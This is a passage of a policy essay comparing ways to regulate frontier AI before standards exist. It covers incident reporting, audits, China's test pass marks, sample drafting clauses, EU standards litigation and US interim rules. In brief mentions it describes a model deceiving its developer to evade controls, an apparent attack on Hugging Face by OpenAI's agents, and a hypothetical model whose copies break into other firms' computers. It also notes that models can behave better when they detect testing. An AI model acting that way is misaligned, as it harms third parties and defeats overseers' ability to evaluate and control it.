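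2. It defines tiers of risk using abilities it can measure. At least one tier has to lie beyond what its current models can do, and it has to estimate when it will get there.
3. It tests the model before release and runs lighter tests at set points along the way, for example when training reaches a certain amount of computing power.
4. It decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and holds the model back if it isn't.
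5. It sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release.
6. It keeps watching after release and reports serious incidents.

The code also calls for outside experts to test the model, with two exceptions. A developer can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looked for qualified testers, for instance through a public call open for 20 working days, and found none. The second exception is sensible while qualified testers are scarce, but it would be easy to abuse.

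Compared with SB 53, the code closes some of the gaps Stelling and colleagues found, since a developer can't satisfy it with vague descriptions alone. Step 4 remains weak because the company still sets the level of risk it will accept.

### Incident reports

For a reporting duty, the drafter has to know what counts as an incident, and the three state laws show how a definition can go wrong. They share one almost word for word. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

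- a theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, on the same scale as in the FRONTIER Act;
- a loss of control that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

If thieves copied the weights of a frontier model tomorrow, the developer would not have to report it until somebody got hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents killed nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it would count only under the fourth heading, and only if the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as attacking someone else. The fourth heading also excludes behaviour during an evaluation designed to bring it out, and lawyers could dispute whether that exclusion applies. California evidently saw part of the problem, because its whistleblower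 provisions use a wider definition that includes thefts and tampering that damage only property.

The European code does better here. It gives a developer two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach (including theft of model weights), 10 days for a death and 15 days for other serious harm. Under the code, a report is also not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies a little less reluctant to file.

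Regulators can't easily check for incidents that a company keeps quiet about. The state laws let members of the public file reports, which helps if the victim is outside the company. Any company that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ operations has to report incidents, but the fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to AGORA's copy of the Californian law and the New York State Legislature's text of its own. A well-funded start-up with few sales could therefore ignore the duty without being fined.

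A reporting rule also has to get the information to people who can use it. The state offices will publish anonymised summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. That is far too slow to warn another developer about an attack, so the warning within three days in the interim-rule example would be a useful addition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries it examined had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

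### Outside assessment

A rule that requires an assessment before a standard exists must give the assessor something else to measure against. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the developer's own framework and the duties in the statute. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may hold a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor may see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents, but the developer can forbid copying or note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises. The developer must publish the report, with redactions, within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the laws of California and New York have no comparable audit requirement.

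Under the Illinois law, the auditor mainly checks whether the developer has "substantially complied". As with the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, a company whose framework promises little could pass every time. The law also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards, which exist for company accounts but not for the safety of AI models.

The audit should still catch a company that publishes one policy and practises another. I expect the most valuable part to be a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. An auditor can judge that without an agreed way to measure a model, and governance is where Stelling and colleagues found the widest gap between ordinary and best practice.

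### A stated outcome

A drafter can also name the result and leave the method to the company. The AI Act, for example, requires developers of high-risk systems to bring the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Such a rule needs much less technical detail and can cover products not yet invented. The usual way to check compliance is a safety case. Feakins and colleagues explain that safety cases come from regulation that sets goals and lets engineers argue for their own solution. They criticise a proposal to turn AI safety cases into fixed standards, because it would remove the flexibility that justifies using them.

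Safety cases typically fail by becoming "paper safety", which only confirms what everyone already believed. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence had accepted the aircraft's safety case, but an official review three years later found that its writers had left more than 40% of the hazards open, and that nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

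An outcome rule depends on a regulator who can recognise a bad safety argument. Britain's nuclear inspectors have had decades to learn how. A new AI office with a handful of staff would have trouble, especially since it would be judging arguments about systems that even their developers don't fully understand. If the regulator is weak, a developer will probably keep doing what it already does and write a persuasive justification for it.

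### A fixed number

Numerical thresholds are easy to enforce. A rule can use them to determine who is covered, as with 10²⁶ operations, or who passes, and these two uses require different amounts of knowledge.

The coverage test in a provisional rule only has to be roughly right. California's law, which tells the state's Department of Technology to review the thresholds every year, says a developer should be able to tell before training whether it will be covered, and outsiders should be able to verify it. A threshold based on computing power meets both criteria well, but a developer can stay below it and still build a very capable model, for example by distillation. The World Internet Conference report defines frontier AI by capability and sets no threshold for computing power. That is closer to what regulators care about, but a company would not know whether the rule applied until it had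 built the model. California's compromise, a computing-power threshold reviewed every year, is reasonable, though the department can only recommend a new number and the legislature has to adopt it.

Setting a pass mark takes much more knowledge, because a valid test must exist first. China has gone further than anyone else in setting pass marks for generative AI, and its sequence of rules is now complete.

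### China's path from interim measures to a national standard

The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI that took effect on 15 August 2023. According to Zhang and colleagues, providers of public-facing services that could influence opinion have to pass a security assessment and register before launch. Their models must uphold core socialist values, avoid discrimination, deal fairly in commercial matters, respect individual rights, and be adequately transparent and reliable. The measures contained no test for these requirements, so a provider could not tell whether its model would pass.

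TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, filled the gap with a technical document. It circulated a draft in October 2023 and published the final text on 29 February 2024, six and a half months after the measures took effect. The document could appear so fast partly because it was not a formal standard. It listed 31 risks and set numerical requirements for testing them.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
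|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers on the listed risks | 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Harmless questions it should answer | 300 from a bank of 500 | Refuses at most 5% |

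Provincial officials could then check a provider's assessment against the same figures. The Cyberspace Administration counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024, so the figures evidently did not stop companies from launching products.

The national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, followed in April 2025 and applied from 1 November. It is formally a recommended standard, but it details an assessment that providers can't avoid. It keeps the stopgap's 31 categories, and the pass marks for answers appear to be unchanged. If so, figures that a committee first proposed in October 2023 became permanent, although models had changed a great deal in the meantime. The stopgap saved companies from rebuilding their tests, but it also settled the standard's content before anyone had much experience with it.

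The sample sizes are sound. A model that gives acceptable answers 88% of the time has about a 3% chance of scoring at least 900 out of 1,000, while one at 92% has about a 99% chance. The cap on needless refusals is also a good idea because it addresses the complaint that the interim measures push chatbots to refuse harmless questions. The weak point is that the provider writes its own question bank and can train the model on similar questions until it passes.

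Sampling also suits some risks much better than others. The authorities may tolerate a model if one in ten of its answers about history offends them. A 10% failure rate would be unacceptable for instructions on making a nerve agent, because one good answer is enough to cause harm. The Chinese numbers were never meant for such risks. Zhang and colleagues describe the rules as aimed mainly at content and security harms, and urge regulators to require tests for catastrophic risks too. Some of this testing has begun outside the standard. In November 2025, a government-affiliated institute tested 15 Chinese models that write code and rated two of them high risk, partly because of concern that amateurs could use such models to produce complete attack programs.

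### Conditions for a single product

When an aircraft has a "novel or unusual" design feature that existing rules don't adequately cover, the US Federal Aviation Administration writes special conditions for that design. These must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. The agency usually publishes them for comment first, and they apply only to that product.

In 2007, for example, the Federal Aviation Administration set nine conditions for the lithium-ion batteries on the Boeing 787, because its existing battery rules were written for older, less flammable types. One condition required the design to prevent a self-sustaining, uncontrolled rise in temperature. Boeing calculated that a battery would give off smoke less than once in ten million flight hours. In January 2013, when the fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours, batteries gave off smoke on two aircraft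 within nine days, and the agency grounded the 787 for about three months. Investigators concluded that Boeing had not designed for the worst effects of a short circuit inside a cell, and that the agency had failed to notice.

The special conditions identified the right danger five years ahead but relied on Boeing's assumptions about how to test for it. A consensus standard with tougher tests came out in March 2008, five months after the conditions, but the agency did not make Boeing use it on the 787.

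This approach would be harder to apply to AI. The aviation agency sees every design before it flies, and it can ask for equivalent safety because it knows how safe ordinary aircraft are. An AI regulator usually has neither advantage, so it would need a waiting period before release, like the one Amodei has proposed, and a previous model to compare with. With both in place, this approach could be the most precise one available. For example, if a new model could operate industrial machinery, the regulator could set conditions for that ability and leave the rest of the product alone. But a small office would have to do the work, and at the current pace of releases, it might not finish the conditions for one model until after the next was out.

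### One clause, drafted three ways

Suppose an AI office wants a provisional rule on testing before release, to apply from January. Its drafter is thinking of chatbots that might explain how to build a weapon. A process version could read:

> Before releasing a frontier model, a developer shall have people who did not train the model test it for at least ten working days. The testers shall test it in the settings where customers will use it, and shall look for ways it could cause catastrophic harm, including ways not on any existing list. The developer shall send the Office the results and its reasons for release. If the developer later learns of a dangerous ability that the tests missed, it shall tell the Office within five days.

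An outcome version is shorter:

> A developer must not release a frontier model unless it can show, with a written argument and supporting evidence, that the model will not make it materially easier for anyone to cause catastrophic harm.

A version with a fixed number could be:

> A developer shall not release a frontier model unless the model gives a prohibited answer to no more than 10 of 1,000 questions. The Office shall draw them at random from its own question bank on biological, chemical and cyber weapons.

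In July a developer releases a model that is very good at long tasks. When a customer runs several copies at once, the copies divide the work and sometimes, without being asked, break into other companies' computers to finish sooner.

The fixed number does not cover the July model's danger at all. The model answers questions about weapons as carefully as its predecessors and gives four prohibited answers out of 1,000, so the developer can truthfully advertise that it passed the government's test. The test is good at what it measures, since a model that gives prohibited answers 2% of the time has only about a 1% chance of passing. But even for the danger the drafter had in mind, the pass mark leaves attackers a good chance. A model that gives prohibited answers 0.5% of the time almost always passes, and someone who can try 200 questions has about a 63% chance of getting at least one prohibited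 answer, if each try is independent. To cover the July model, the Office would have to design a new test and amend the rule, and even with an interim rule it would not finish until after the next release or two.

The outcome version also fails to cover the July model, though it should be the most adaptable. It forbids making it easier for "any person" to cause harm, but here the model causes harm that no person intended. The drafter assumed misuse, even though the sentence looked completely general. Adding "or that the model itself will not cause it" extends the duty to the July model. But the developer will only argue about dangers it has thought of, and the Office will only question that argument if it has thought of others. In practice, the clause would matter mostly after the first break-in, when the Office could show that the developer's argument had left out a danger it should have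 considered.

The process version at least gives testers a chance to find the ability before release. That chance depends almost entirely on the phrase about the settings in which customers will use the model, because testers who only chat with it would see nothing unusual but might if they ran ten copies with internet access for a week. Ten days might well not be enough, since Ziosi and colleagues point out that methods for anticipating misuse are immature for models whose abilities depend on prompts and connected tools. Some models also behave better when they can tell they are being tested. If testing misses the ability, the five-day duty limits the damage, because the five days start with the first customer complaint. The clause's main defect is that even if the testers do find the break-ins, the developer can send in the results, give its reasons and release the model the same afternoon.

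The process version is the best starting point for an office that does not know what the next model will do, provided the drafter adds one sentence from the outcome version: if the tests show that the model can cause catastrophic harm, on its own or when someone uses it, the developer may not release it until it has shown the Office that a safeguard works. Numbers are still useful for the length of testing and reporting deadlines, which a drafter can set sensibly without that knowledge. Ten working days may be too few, but the office can learn that from the first few sets of results and change the figure.

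## Who gets a say and who can check the decision

Companies accept a consensus standard partly because their own experts helped to agree on it. A provisional rule has no such agreement behind it and may bind companies that opposed every line, so they need other reasons to accept it. So do the people it should protect, such as the job applicants whom biased CV-sorting software rejects. Six tests cover most of what either group could reasonably ask:

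1. Elected lawmakers have given the rule-maker clear power over the subject.
2. The government publishes the text and its reasons.
3. People affected can comment beforehand or soon after the rule takes effect.
4. Developers with similar models get similar treatment.
5. A court can review the rule and cancel it.
6. The rule ends on a stated date unless somebody renews it.

The six tests don't measure whether a rule reduces any risk, so a useless rule could pass them all. A rule can also pass one test and fail another. The law Congress passed against TikTok in 2024 had clear authority and allowed quick court review, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025, but it singled out one app and its Chinese owner by name.

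In an emergency, the comment period is the only step officials may not have time for, and they can hold it afterwards. Lawmakers can decide years in advance who has authority to issue the rule, how courts will review it and when it expires, and officials can write down their reasons in an afternoon. If publishing all of those reasons would show attackers how to get around a safeguard, officials can publish a summary and show a judge the rest.

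### Consensus standards under the same tests

It would be unfair to hold a provisional rule to these tests without also applying them to the standard it replaces. Two European court rulings have made it harder to avoid asking whether such standards pass.

The earlier case began with a youth centre in Dublin whose floors and ceilings cracked so badly that nobody could use it. The builder spent €1.5 million on repairs and sued the supplier of the crushed rock under the floors. An Irish court found that the rock failed the Irish version of a harmonised standard, and the case eventually reached the EU's top court. In *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a harmonised standard "forms part of EU law" once the Commission has cited it. A private body writes the text, but the Commission requests it, has to monitor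 the work in detail, and gives it legal effect by citing it.

The judges also held that the presumption of conformity lets a product circulate freely in the EU but does not decide whether the seller has kept a contract. The ruling concerned an older law on construction products. If courts apply the same reasoning to AI, a firm that follows a cited standard on bias could sell its CV-sorting software across Europe and still lose a contract case to a dissatisfied customer.

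#### Reading the text

If a standard is part of the law, people should be able to read it without paying. Two campaign groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission in 2018 for four harmonised standards cited under EU laws on toys and chemicals, according to *Is it really all about the money*, an academic article on the case. The Commission refused because CEN held the copyright. In *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union found an overriding public interest in disclosure.

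A Dutch case about cigarettes extended the principle in April 2026. An anti-smoking foundation wanted to check whether cigarettes exceeded the legal limits for tar and nicotine, but the measuring methods were in ISO standards that the EU had not published. *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) requires access to such standards to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that it did not affect their copyright. A small firm may therefore be able to read a cited AI standard for free but not copy its text into a compliance product.

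Free access could also reduce standards bodies' income from sales. Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024) reports that the campaigners' lawyers expected the ruling to stop national standards bodies from selling these documents and to force a full reset of the European system. If sales fall, the bodies will need more public money or higher membership fees, and higher fees would make it harder for small organisations to take part. ISO and IEC have sued the Commission over access to their standards, arguing among other things that it should have consulted them first (Official Journal of the European Union, *Action brought on 6 December 2024*, 2025).

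#### Getting into the room

Anyone who wants to change a standard needs to see it before it is finished. In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, complained to the European Ombudsman that large technology companies dominated the committee writing the AI standards. It said the Commission should make the committee publish its minutes, working papers and members' affiliations.

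In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission disputed the claim of domination but confirmed most of the claims about secrecy. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies that take part. Their code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who gave them information that isn't in the official minutes, unless that person agrees. The committee's online platform shows which national body appointed each expert, but not who employs them.

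The best evidence against industry domination is a survey that the committee's inclusiveness group launched in March 2025. In it, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts. But an independent may be a consultant with industry clients, so the complainant wanted consultants to disclose them. The survey results are on the closed platform, and a count of members does not show who does the drafting. Other evidence against domination is that an organisation for small businesses leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management, and that ANEC, the consumer body, has experts in every working group.

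Taking part in standards work costs a lot over several years. The EU pays the four organisations that represent small firms, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions a combined €4.2 million or so a year, for standards on every subject. The Commission says this covers most of their costs, but that they still struggle with the length of the process and a lack of skills. The environmental organisation mostly monitors the AI work. A large developer can probably easily afford to send several engineers.

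The complainant wanted the committee to follow the rules for the Commission's own expert groups. The Commission objected that the conflict-of-interest rules would exclude AI developers, whose expertise the committee needs. This is a fair objection to banning people with an interest, but not to requiring disclosure, because experts can disclose their employer and still take part.

The Commission can also see more of the committee's work than the public can. Seven of its officials are registered as observers, and in February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. But when the complainant asked for agendas, minutes and affiliations, the Commission said that it did not receive the agendas and minutes directly and had no documents showing the affiliations. It can therefore monitor the work, as *James Elliott* requires, without holding documents that the public could request.

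#### The Ombudsman's decision

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press the bodies for more transparency.

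The finding clears the Commission but not the committee, because the Ombudsman investigates EU institutions and has no power over CEN and CENELEC. The Commission is also free to ignore her suggestions. It remains unclear whether the public has a right to working papers such as minutes and lists of participants. She noted in April, in the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the 2024 ruling covered finished standards and did not settle this question. The Commission thinks it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.

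Anjinho was harsher about rushed lawmaking a year earlier. She found maladministration in the Commission's urgent package on sustainability rules because the Commission had not justified the urgency and had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment (MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025)). Officials who adopt a fallback rule should expect the same scrutiny, and the easiest way to protect themselves is to explain the urgency in writing.

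Consumer groups want standards committees to decide less. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) calls for laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion, and for a check that each bill does not delegate lawmaking to them. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, suggests that the Commission use common specifications for safety and rights concerns that the standards miss. Both proposals depend on officials writing the missing detail themselves, and it is doubtful that they could do so for something like an acceptable level of bias. But choosing that level is a political decision, and the people who lose from it can't vote out a committee as they could a government.

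### Why export controls escape ordinary review

The June order against Anthropic rested on export-control law, and decisions under that law are exempt from most of the ordinary checks on American agencies. The first sentence of the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024), 50 U.S.C. 4821, exempts decisions under the Export Control Reform Act from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, which make up most of the Administrative Procedure Act. Section 553 requires agencies to give notice and take comments. Sections 554 to 557 govern formal hearings. Sections 701 to 706 let people sue an agency and let judges cancel a decision that is arbitrary or unlawful.

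Under the two exceptions, Commerce must offer a hearing before it fines a company for breaking an export control or an anti-boycott rule. Anthropic therefore had a right to a hearing before any fine for defying the letter, but not to one about the letter itself.

Congress did this because an exporter who hears about a coming control can ship early, and because the evidence often comes from intelligence agencies. Those reasons are much stronger for chips bound for a foreign army than for a product Americans already use at home.

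Courts have still heard a few such cases. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit reviewed an export penalty despite a similar exemption in an earlier law, because the official had plainly gone beyond the statute. In 2014 it ruled for Ralls, a Chinese-owned company that President Obama had ordered to sell four wind-farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon. The statute in that case barred courts from reviewing the president's decision, but the judges held that the Constitution entitled Ralls to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

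Neither case would have helped Legion LegalTech much. The software company sued over the June letter as a customer, and the government had not ordered it to do anything. It would also have had to show that treating remote use of a model as an export was plainly outside the law, not just a poor reading of it.

Another weakness of Commerce's power to set interim controls on emerging technology is that, under 50 U.S.C. 4817, the controls apply to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes public comment. Commerce could not have taken comments on Fable 5 in the three days before its letter. It might answer that it consulted on AI as a category in 2018, but without ordinary review a court may never decide whether that was enough.

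Commerce can still use the normal procedure voluntarily. It asked for comments on the AI diffusion rule of January 2025, even though that rule relied on the same exemption. Congress could keep the exemption for goods, software and model weights that leave the country, and restore court review when a control takes a product away from users in the United States.

### Can comments change a rule already in force?

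An interim final rule invites comments only after it has become binding. Judges have long doubted that this is good enough. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit observed that people naturally become more defensive once they have made a final decision. By then, officials will have defended the rule in public and perhaps in court, and some companies will have spent money to comply and won't want it reopened. The contraceptive exemptions of 2017 fit this account, since the departments left them almost unchanged after taking comments.

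The best evidence on the other side is a medical privacy rule, which is also a close match for AI incident reporting. In August 2009 the US health department issued an interim final rule on when hospitals and insurers must tell patients about leaked records. A hospital could stay silent if it judged that the leak posed no significant risk of harm. Members of Congress and privacy groups objected that this let hospitals judge their own cases. The final rule reversed the burden of proof, and a hospital must now report a leak unless it can show a low probability that the records were compromised.

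Late comments changed the most important sentence in that rule, but the process took 41 months. At the recent pace, one AI laboratory would release about 25 frontier models in that time.

A lawsuit sometimes changes a rule when public comments have not. In 2021, several departments used an interim rule to instruct arbitrators to start from the insurer's usual rate when settling disputes over surprise medical bills. The departments dropped the instruction in 2022, after a Texas court struck it down.

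Comments on an ordinary proposal also have limited influence, partly because agency staff have usually worked on it for months before publishing it. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared almost 1,700 comments with the changes agencies made to more than 30 federal rules. Agencies moved towards what business commenters wanted, but not towards what others wanted. Commenting late is therefore less of a disadvantage than it looks for a consumer group, which may not have had much influence earlier either.

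Late comments also have the advantage that people can describe what the rule actually did. A developer can report, for example, that the five-day deadline produced useless first drafts. From these few cases, I think late comments can improve how a rule works but seldom persuade an agency that it should not have issued it. An AI office could make the most of them by naming the choices it is unsure about and having someone other than the original drafter review the answers. It would still have to issue a final rule, which agencies often fail to do.

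### Capture by the leaders and action against a rival

Officials who have no standard often base their rule on the leading companies' practices. This is quick, and it shows that the requirement is feasible. But those companies have then largely written the rule, and they pay little to comply while their competitors have to catch up.

An advantage like this appeared under the American toy law. Mattel's 2007 recalls of toys with lead paint helped prompt the law's testing requirement. In 2009 the Consumer Product Safety Commission approved Mattel's own laboratories to do the testing, which the law allowed if a company kept them independent of its management. Small toymakers had no laboratories and had to pay outside ones.

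Copying the best practices from all the companies is safer than copying one company's framework. Even the top scorer in Stelling and colleagues' assessment fell well short of the score a company could reach by combining those practices, so no company would face a rule that only described what it already did. But this method can't supply a practice that every company lacks, such as a clear limit on acceptable risk. Officials have to write that themselves or get it from people outside the industry.

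A government can also use a vague power against a company it dislikes, as some critics suspected in June. American law has a remedy for unequal treatment, but it is hard to use. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot strip of land from a homeowner before connecting her to the water supply, but only 15 feet from her neighbours. She said the village was retaliating for an earlier lawsuit, and the Supreme Court let her case go ahead. An AI company would have to show that officials had no rational basis for treating it differently, and in a national security case they can nearly always offer one.

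Requiring officials to state the trigger before they name a company would help with both problems. If Commerce had said in advance which kind of bypass justified a suspension, and had run the same test on rival models, Anthropic could have compared its treatment with that of its rivals. Rivals could also have objected if the trigger matched what one laboratory already did. A trigger that only one company meets would defeat the purpose of this requirement, so officials should publish how many companies they expect the trigger to cover.

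### The instruments compared

The table applies the tests to each instrument as it exists, with one exception. The Commission has not yet written a common specification for AI, so that row follows the procedure in Article 41. The single-company order is the June letter. Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would do better than the letter on reasons, hearings, court review and the end date. Equal treatment would still be doubtful, because the bill does not make clear whether a developer can defend itself by pointing to similar models. The last row shows a harmonised standard for comparison.

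Adding up the scores would be misleading because court review matters most. A judge can cancel a rule made without authority or reasons, but an end date doesn't help a company that goes out of business before the rule expires.

| Instrument | Authority | Text and reasons | Chance to be heard | Equal treatment | Court review | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory default | Pass: lawmakers write it themselves | Pass: text and debates are public | Partly: people can lobby, but years before it applies | Pass: covers everyone above a threshold | Partly: judges can interpret it, or strike it down if unconstitutional | Partly: ends when the standard or final rule arrives, if it does |
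| Common specification | Pass: Article 41 sets the conditions | Pass: the Official Journal prints both | Partly: Commission must consult a forum and member states, not the public | Pass: same text for all providers | Pass: EU courts can annul it, though a company may have to start in a national court | Partly: Commission must repeal it once it cites a standard |
| Code of practice | Partly: the Act provides for it, but outside experts wrote it | Pass: Commission published the code and its assessment | Pass: three drafts, with comments on each | Partly: open to all, but non-signers may get more information requests | Partly: hard to challenge before the Commission enforces a duty | Fail: lasts until a standard that nobody had requested by October 2026 |
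| Interim final rule | Pass: needs a statute, and courts check it | Pass: Federal Register prints both | Partly: comments come after it binds | Pass: covers a whole class of companies | Pass: judges don't defer to the agency on good cause | Fail: none unless the agency or Congress sets one |
| Single-company order | Partly: an export law, stretched to remote use | Fail: private letter without details | Fail: no right to a hearing | Fail: by Anthropic's account, other models with the same weakness stayed available | Fail: only narrow claims survive the exemption | Fail: Commerce chose when to lift it |
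| Postponement | Pass: Parliament and Council voted for it | Partly: reasons published, but no impact assessment | Pass: business and consumer groups both took part | Partly: same dates for all, but products already on sale are exempt | Partly: judges leave timing mostly to lawmakers | Pass: fixed dates in 2027 and 2028 |
| Harmonised standard | Partly: the Act relies on it, but a private committee writes it | Partly: final text open, minutes closed | Partly: anyone can comment at the enquiry, but a seat costs years of work | Partly: same text for all, but large firms can afford more drafters | Partly: EU judges can interpret it once cited | Not needed: permanent, with periodic review |

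## Replacing, renewing or ending a provisional rule

Officials usually adopt a provisional rule under pressure, and that pressure has often passed by the time they need to replace it. By GAO's count, agencies never issued a final rule for 64 of 116 major interim rules. Such a rule can stay in force for decades, depend on repeated renewals, or end while people still need it. Four older American cases suggest that the outcome depends mostly on who has to act to keep the rule in force.

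### Nuclear security orders, replaced after seven years

On 25 February 2002, five months after the 11 September attacks, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the operators of all 104 licensed power reactors to strengthen their security. It called the requirements interim compensatory measures. In 2003 it added orders on access to plants, guards' training and working hours, and the kind of attack a plant must be able to repel. The 2002 order had no end date and applied until the NRC decided otherwise.

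The NRC proposed a permanent rule in October 2006 and published the final version on 27 March 2009. The rule kept most of what the orders required and added lessons from inspections and mock attacks on the plants. Operators had until 31 March 2010 to comply, and many got extra time for building work. The orders stayed in force in the meantime, and in November 2011 the NRC withdrew the parts that the rule had made redundant. The plants had security requirements throughout, but the public waited more than four years for a chance to comment.

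The NRC had practical reasons to finish. An order binds only the companies it names, so the agency would have needed new orders for every future reactor. In 2005 Congress also told it to write a rule on the attacks that plants must withstand, and the NRC finished that rule in 2007. The agency gets most of its budget from fees on the companies it regulates, so the work did not depend on Congress renewing a programme.

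### Pipeline directives, renewed every year

In May 2021 a ransomware attack shut down the Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast. On 27 May the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) ordered critical pipeline operators to report cyberattacks, name a security coordinator and look for gaps in their defences. A second directive on 19 July required specific security measures.

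TSA can issue a directive without notice or comment if it decides that transport security requires one immediately. The statute, which TSA quotes in a 2024 version of the first directive, also exempts the agency from any executive order that requires a cost-benefit analysis. A board of senior officials must ratify the directive within 90 days, but nothing limits the number of renewals.

Each directive had a term of about a year, and TSA has kept renewing both. The agency justified the May 2022 renewal of the first directive by citing intelligence about a continuing threat, according to the Federal Register. The next renewal, in May 2023, made no substantive changes (Federal Register, 2024). By May 2025 the second directive had reached version F, according to *TSA Security Directive Pipeline-2021-02F* (2025), a summary by the security company Dragos.

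In July 2022, TSA (2022) announced plans for a formal rulemaking with public comments. It published a proposal covering both pipelines and railways in November 2024 and took comments until February 2025. The directives were still in force in January 2026, when TSA asked the White House budget office to renew its paperwork approval for the second directive. In that request, TSA (2026) reported that the directive covered about 100 operators, which carry 85% of the country's piped natural gas and hazardous liquids, and that all of them had approved security plans.

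Annual renewal gave TSA regular chances to correct mistakes. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that operators objected to the July 2021 requirements and that the agency rewrote them to allow more flexibility. But operators had to resubmit many of their first plans several times because they did not understand how much detail TSA wanted. TSA had estimated that the yearly plan for checking an operator's defences would take 40 hours, and operators later reported about 160. Operators' compliance staff would probably have raised both problems in an ordinary comment period.

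TSA can renew a directive with a few pages of explanation, but a final rule needs a cost analysis and answers to every significant comment, so the agency has little reason to hurry to finish one.

### Workplace exposure limits from 1968

The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 gave OSHA two years to adopt existing federal and consensus standards without notice and comment. In May 1971 it used this power to adopt about 400 limits on workers' exposure to airborne chemicals. Most came from a 1968 list by a private association of industrial hygienists. Congress wanted to set minimum standards quickly and let OSHA improve them later.

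The power expired after two years, but the exposure limits adopted under it had no end date. The hygienists revise their list every year, but the legal limits stayed at the 1968 figures. In January 1989 OSHA tried to update them with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. A federal appeals court cancelled the whole rule in July 1992, which brought back the limits adopted in 1971. The court found that OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that the old limit left a significant risk and that companies could meet the new one.

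OSHA has since replaced only a small number of them, one substance or group at a time. It still allows workers to breathe air averaging 50 parts per million of carbon monoxide over a shift. The 1989 rule would have cut that to 35, and the hygienists now recommend 25.

OSHA could adopt hundreds of limits at once without evidence on any of them, but needs a full scientific and economic case to change each one. A provisional rule that is much easier to adopt than to replace will probably last. This may be happening with the pass marks in China's generative AI rules, which a committee first wrote for a stopgap document.

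### A chemical security programme that ran out

In October 2006 Congress gave the Department of Homeland Security six months to issue an interim final rule on security at high-risk chemical plants, and set the department's authority to expire after three years. The rule came out on 9 April 2007. Congress then extended the authority repeatedly, at first through spending bills, then for four years in a law of December 2014, and after that for shorter periods. The department never issued a full final rule, so the programme was still running on the interim rule 16 years later.

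The authority ran out at the end of 27 July 2023. Two days earlier, the House of Representatives had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for two years. Senate supporters tried to pass the bill without a recorded vote, but this requires that no senator object, and Rand Paul did. The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the agency that ran the programme could no longer enforce it, inspect the roughly 3,200 plants it covered, or check whether people with access to dangerous chemicals were on the terrorist watch list.

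Hardly anyone in Congress had voted for this outcome. The pipeline directives also expire, but the officials who run them can renew them. Renewing the chemical programme required both houses of Congress to act by a particular day.

### The AI diffusion rule

BIS, the export control agency, issued the AI diffusion rule in the last week of the Biden administration. The interim final rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it and until January 2026 for the rest. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the rule required exporters to get a licence to send advanced AI chips to many more countries, and BIS would start refusing licences once a country had received its allocation. Exceptions covered 18 allies and partners.

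The rule also added a control on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. It exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, so its scope would shrink as open models improved.

#### Announced but not rescinded

In a press release on 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive", told enforcement staff not to apply them, and promised a replacement. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) notes that the web version of the release described the rescission as "announced" and the PDF version as "initiated".

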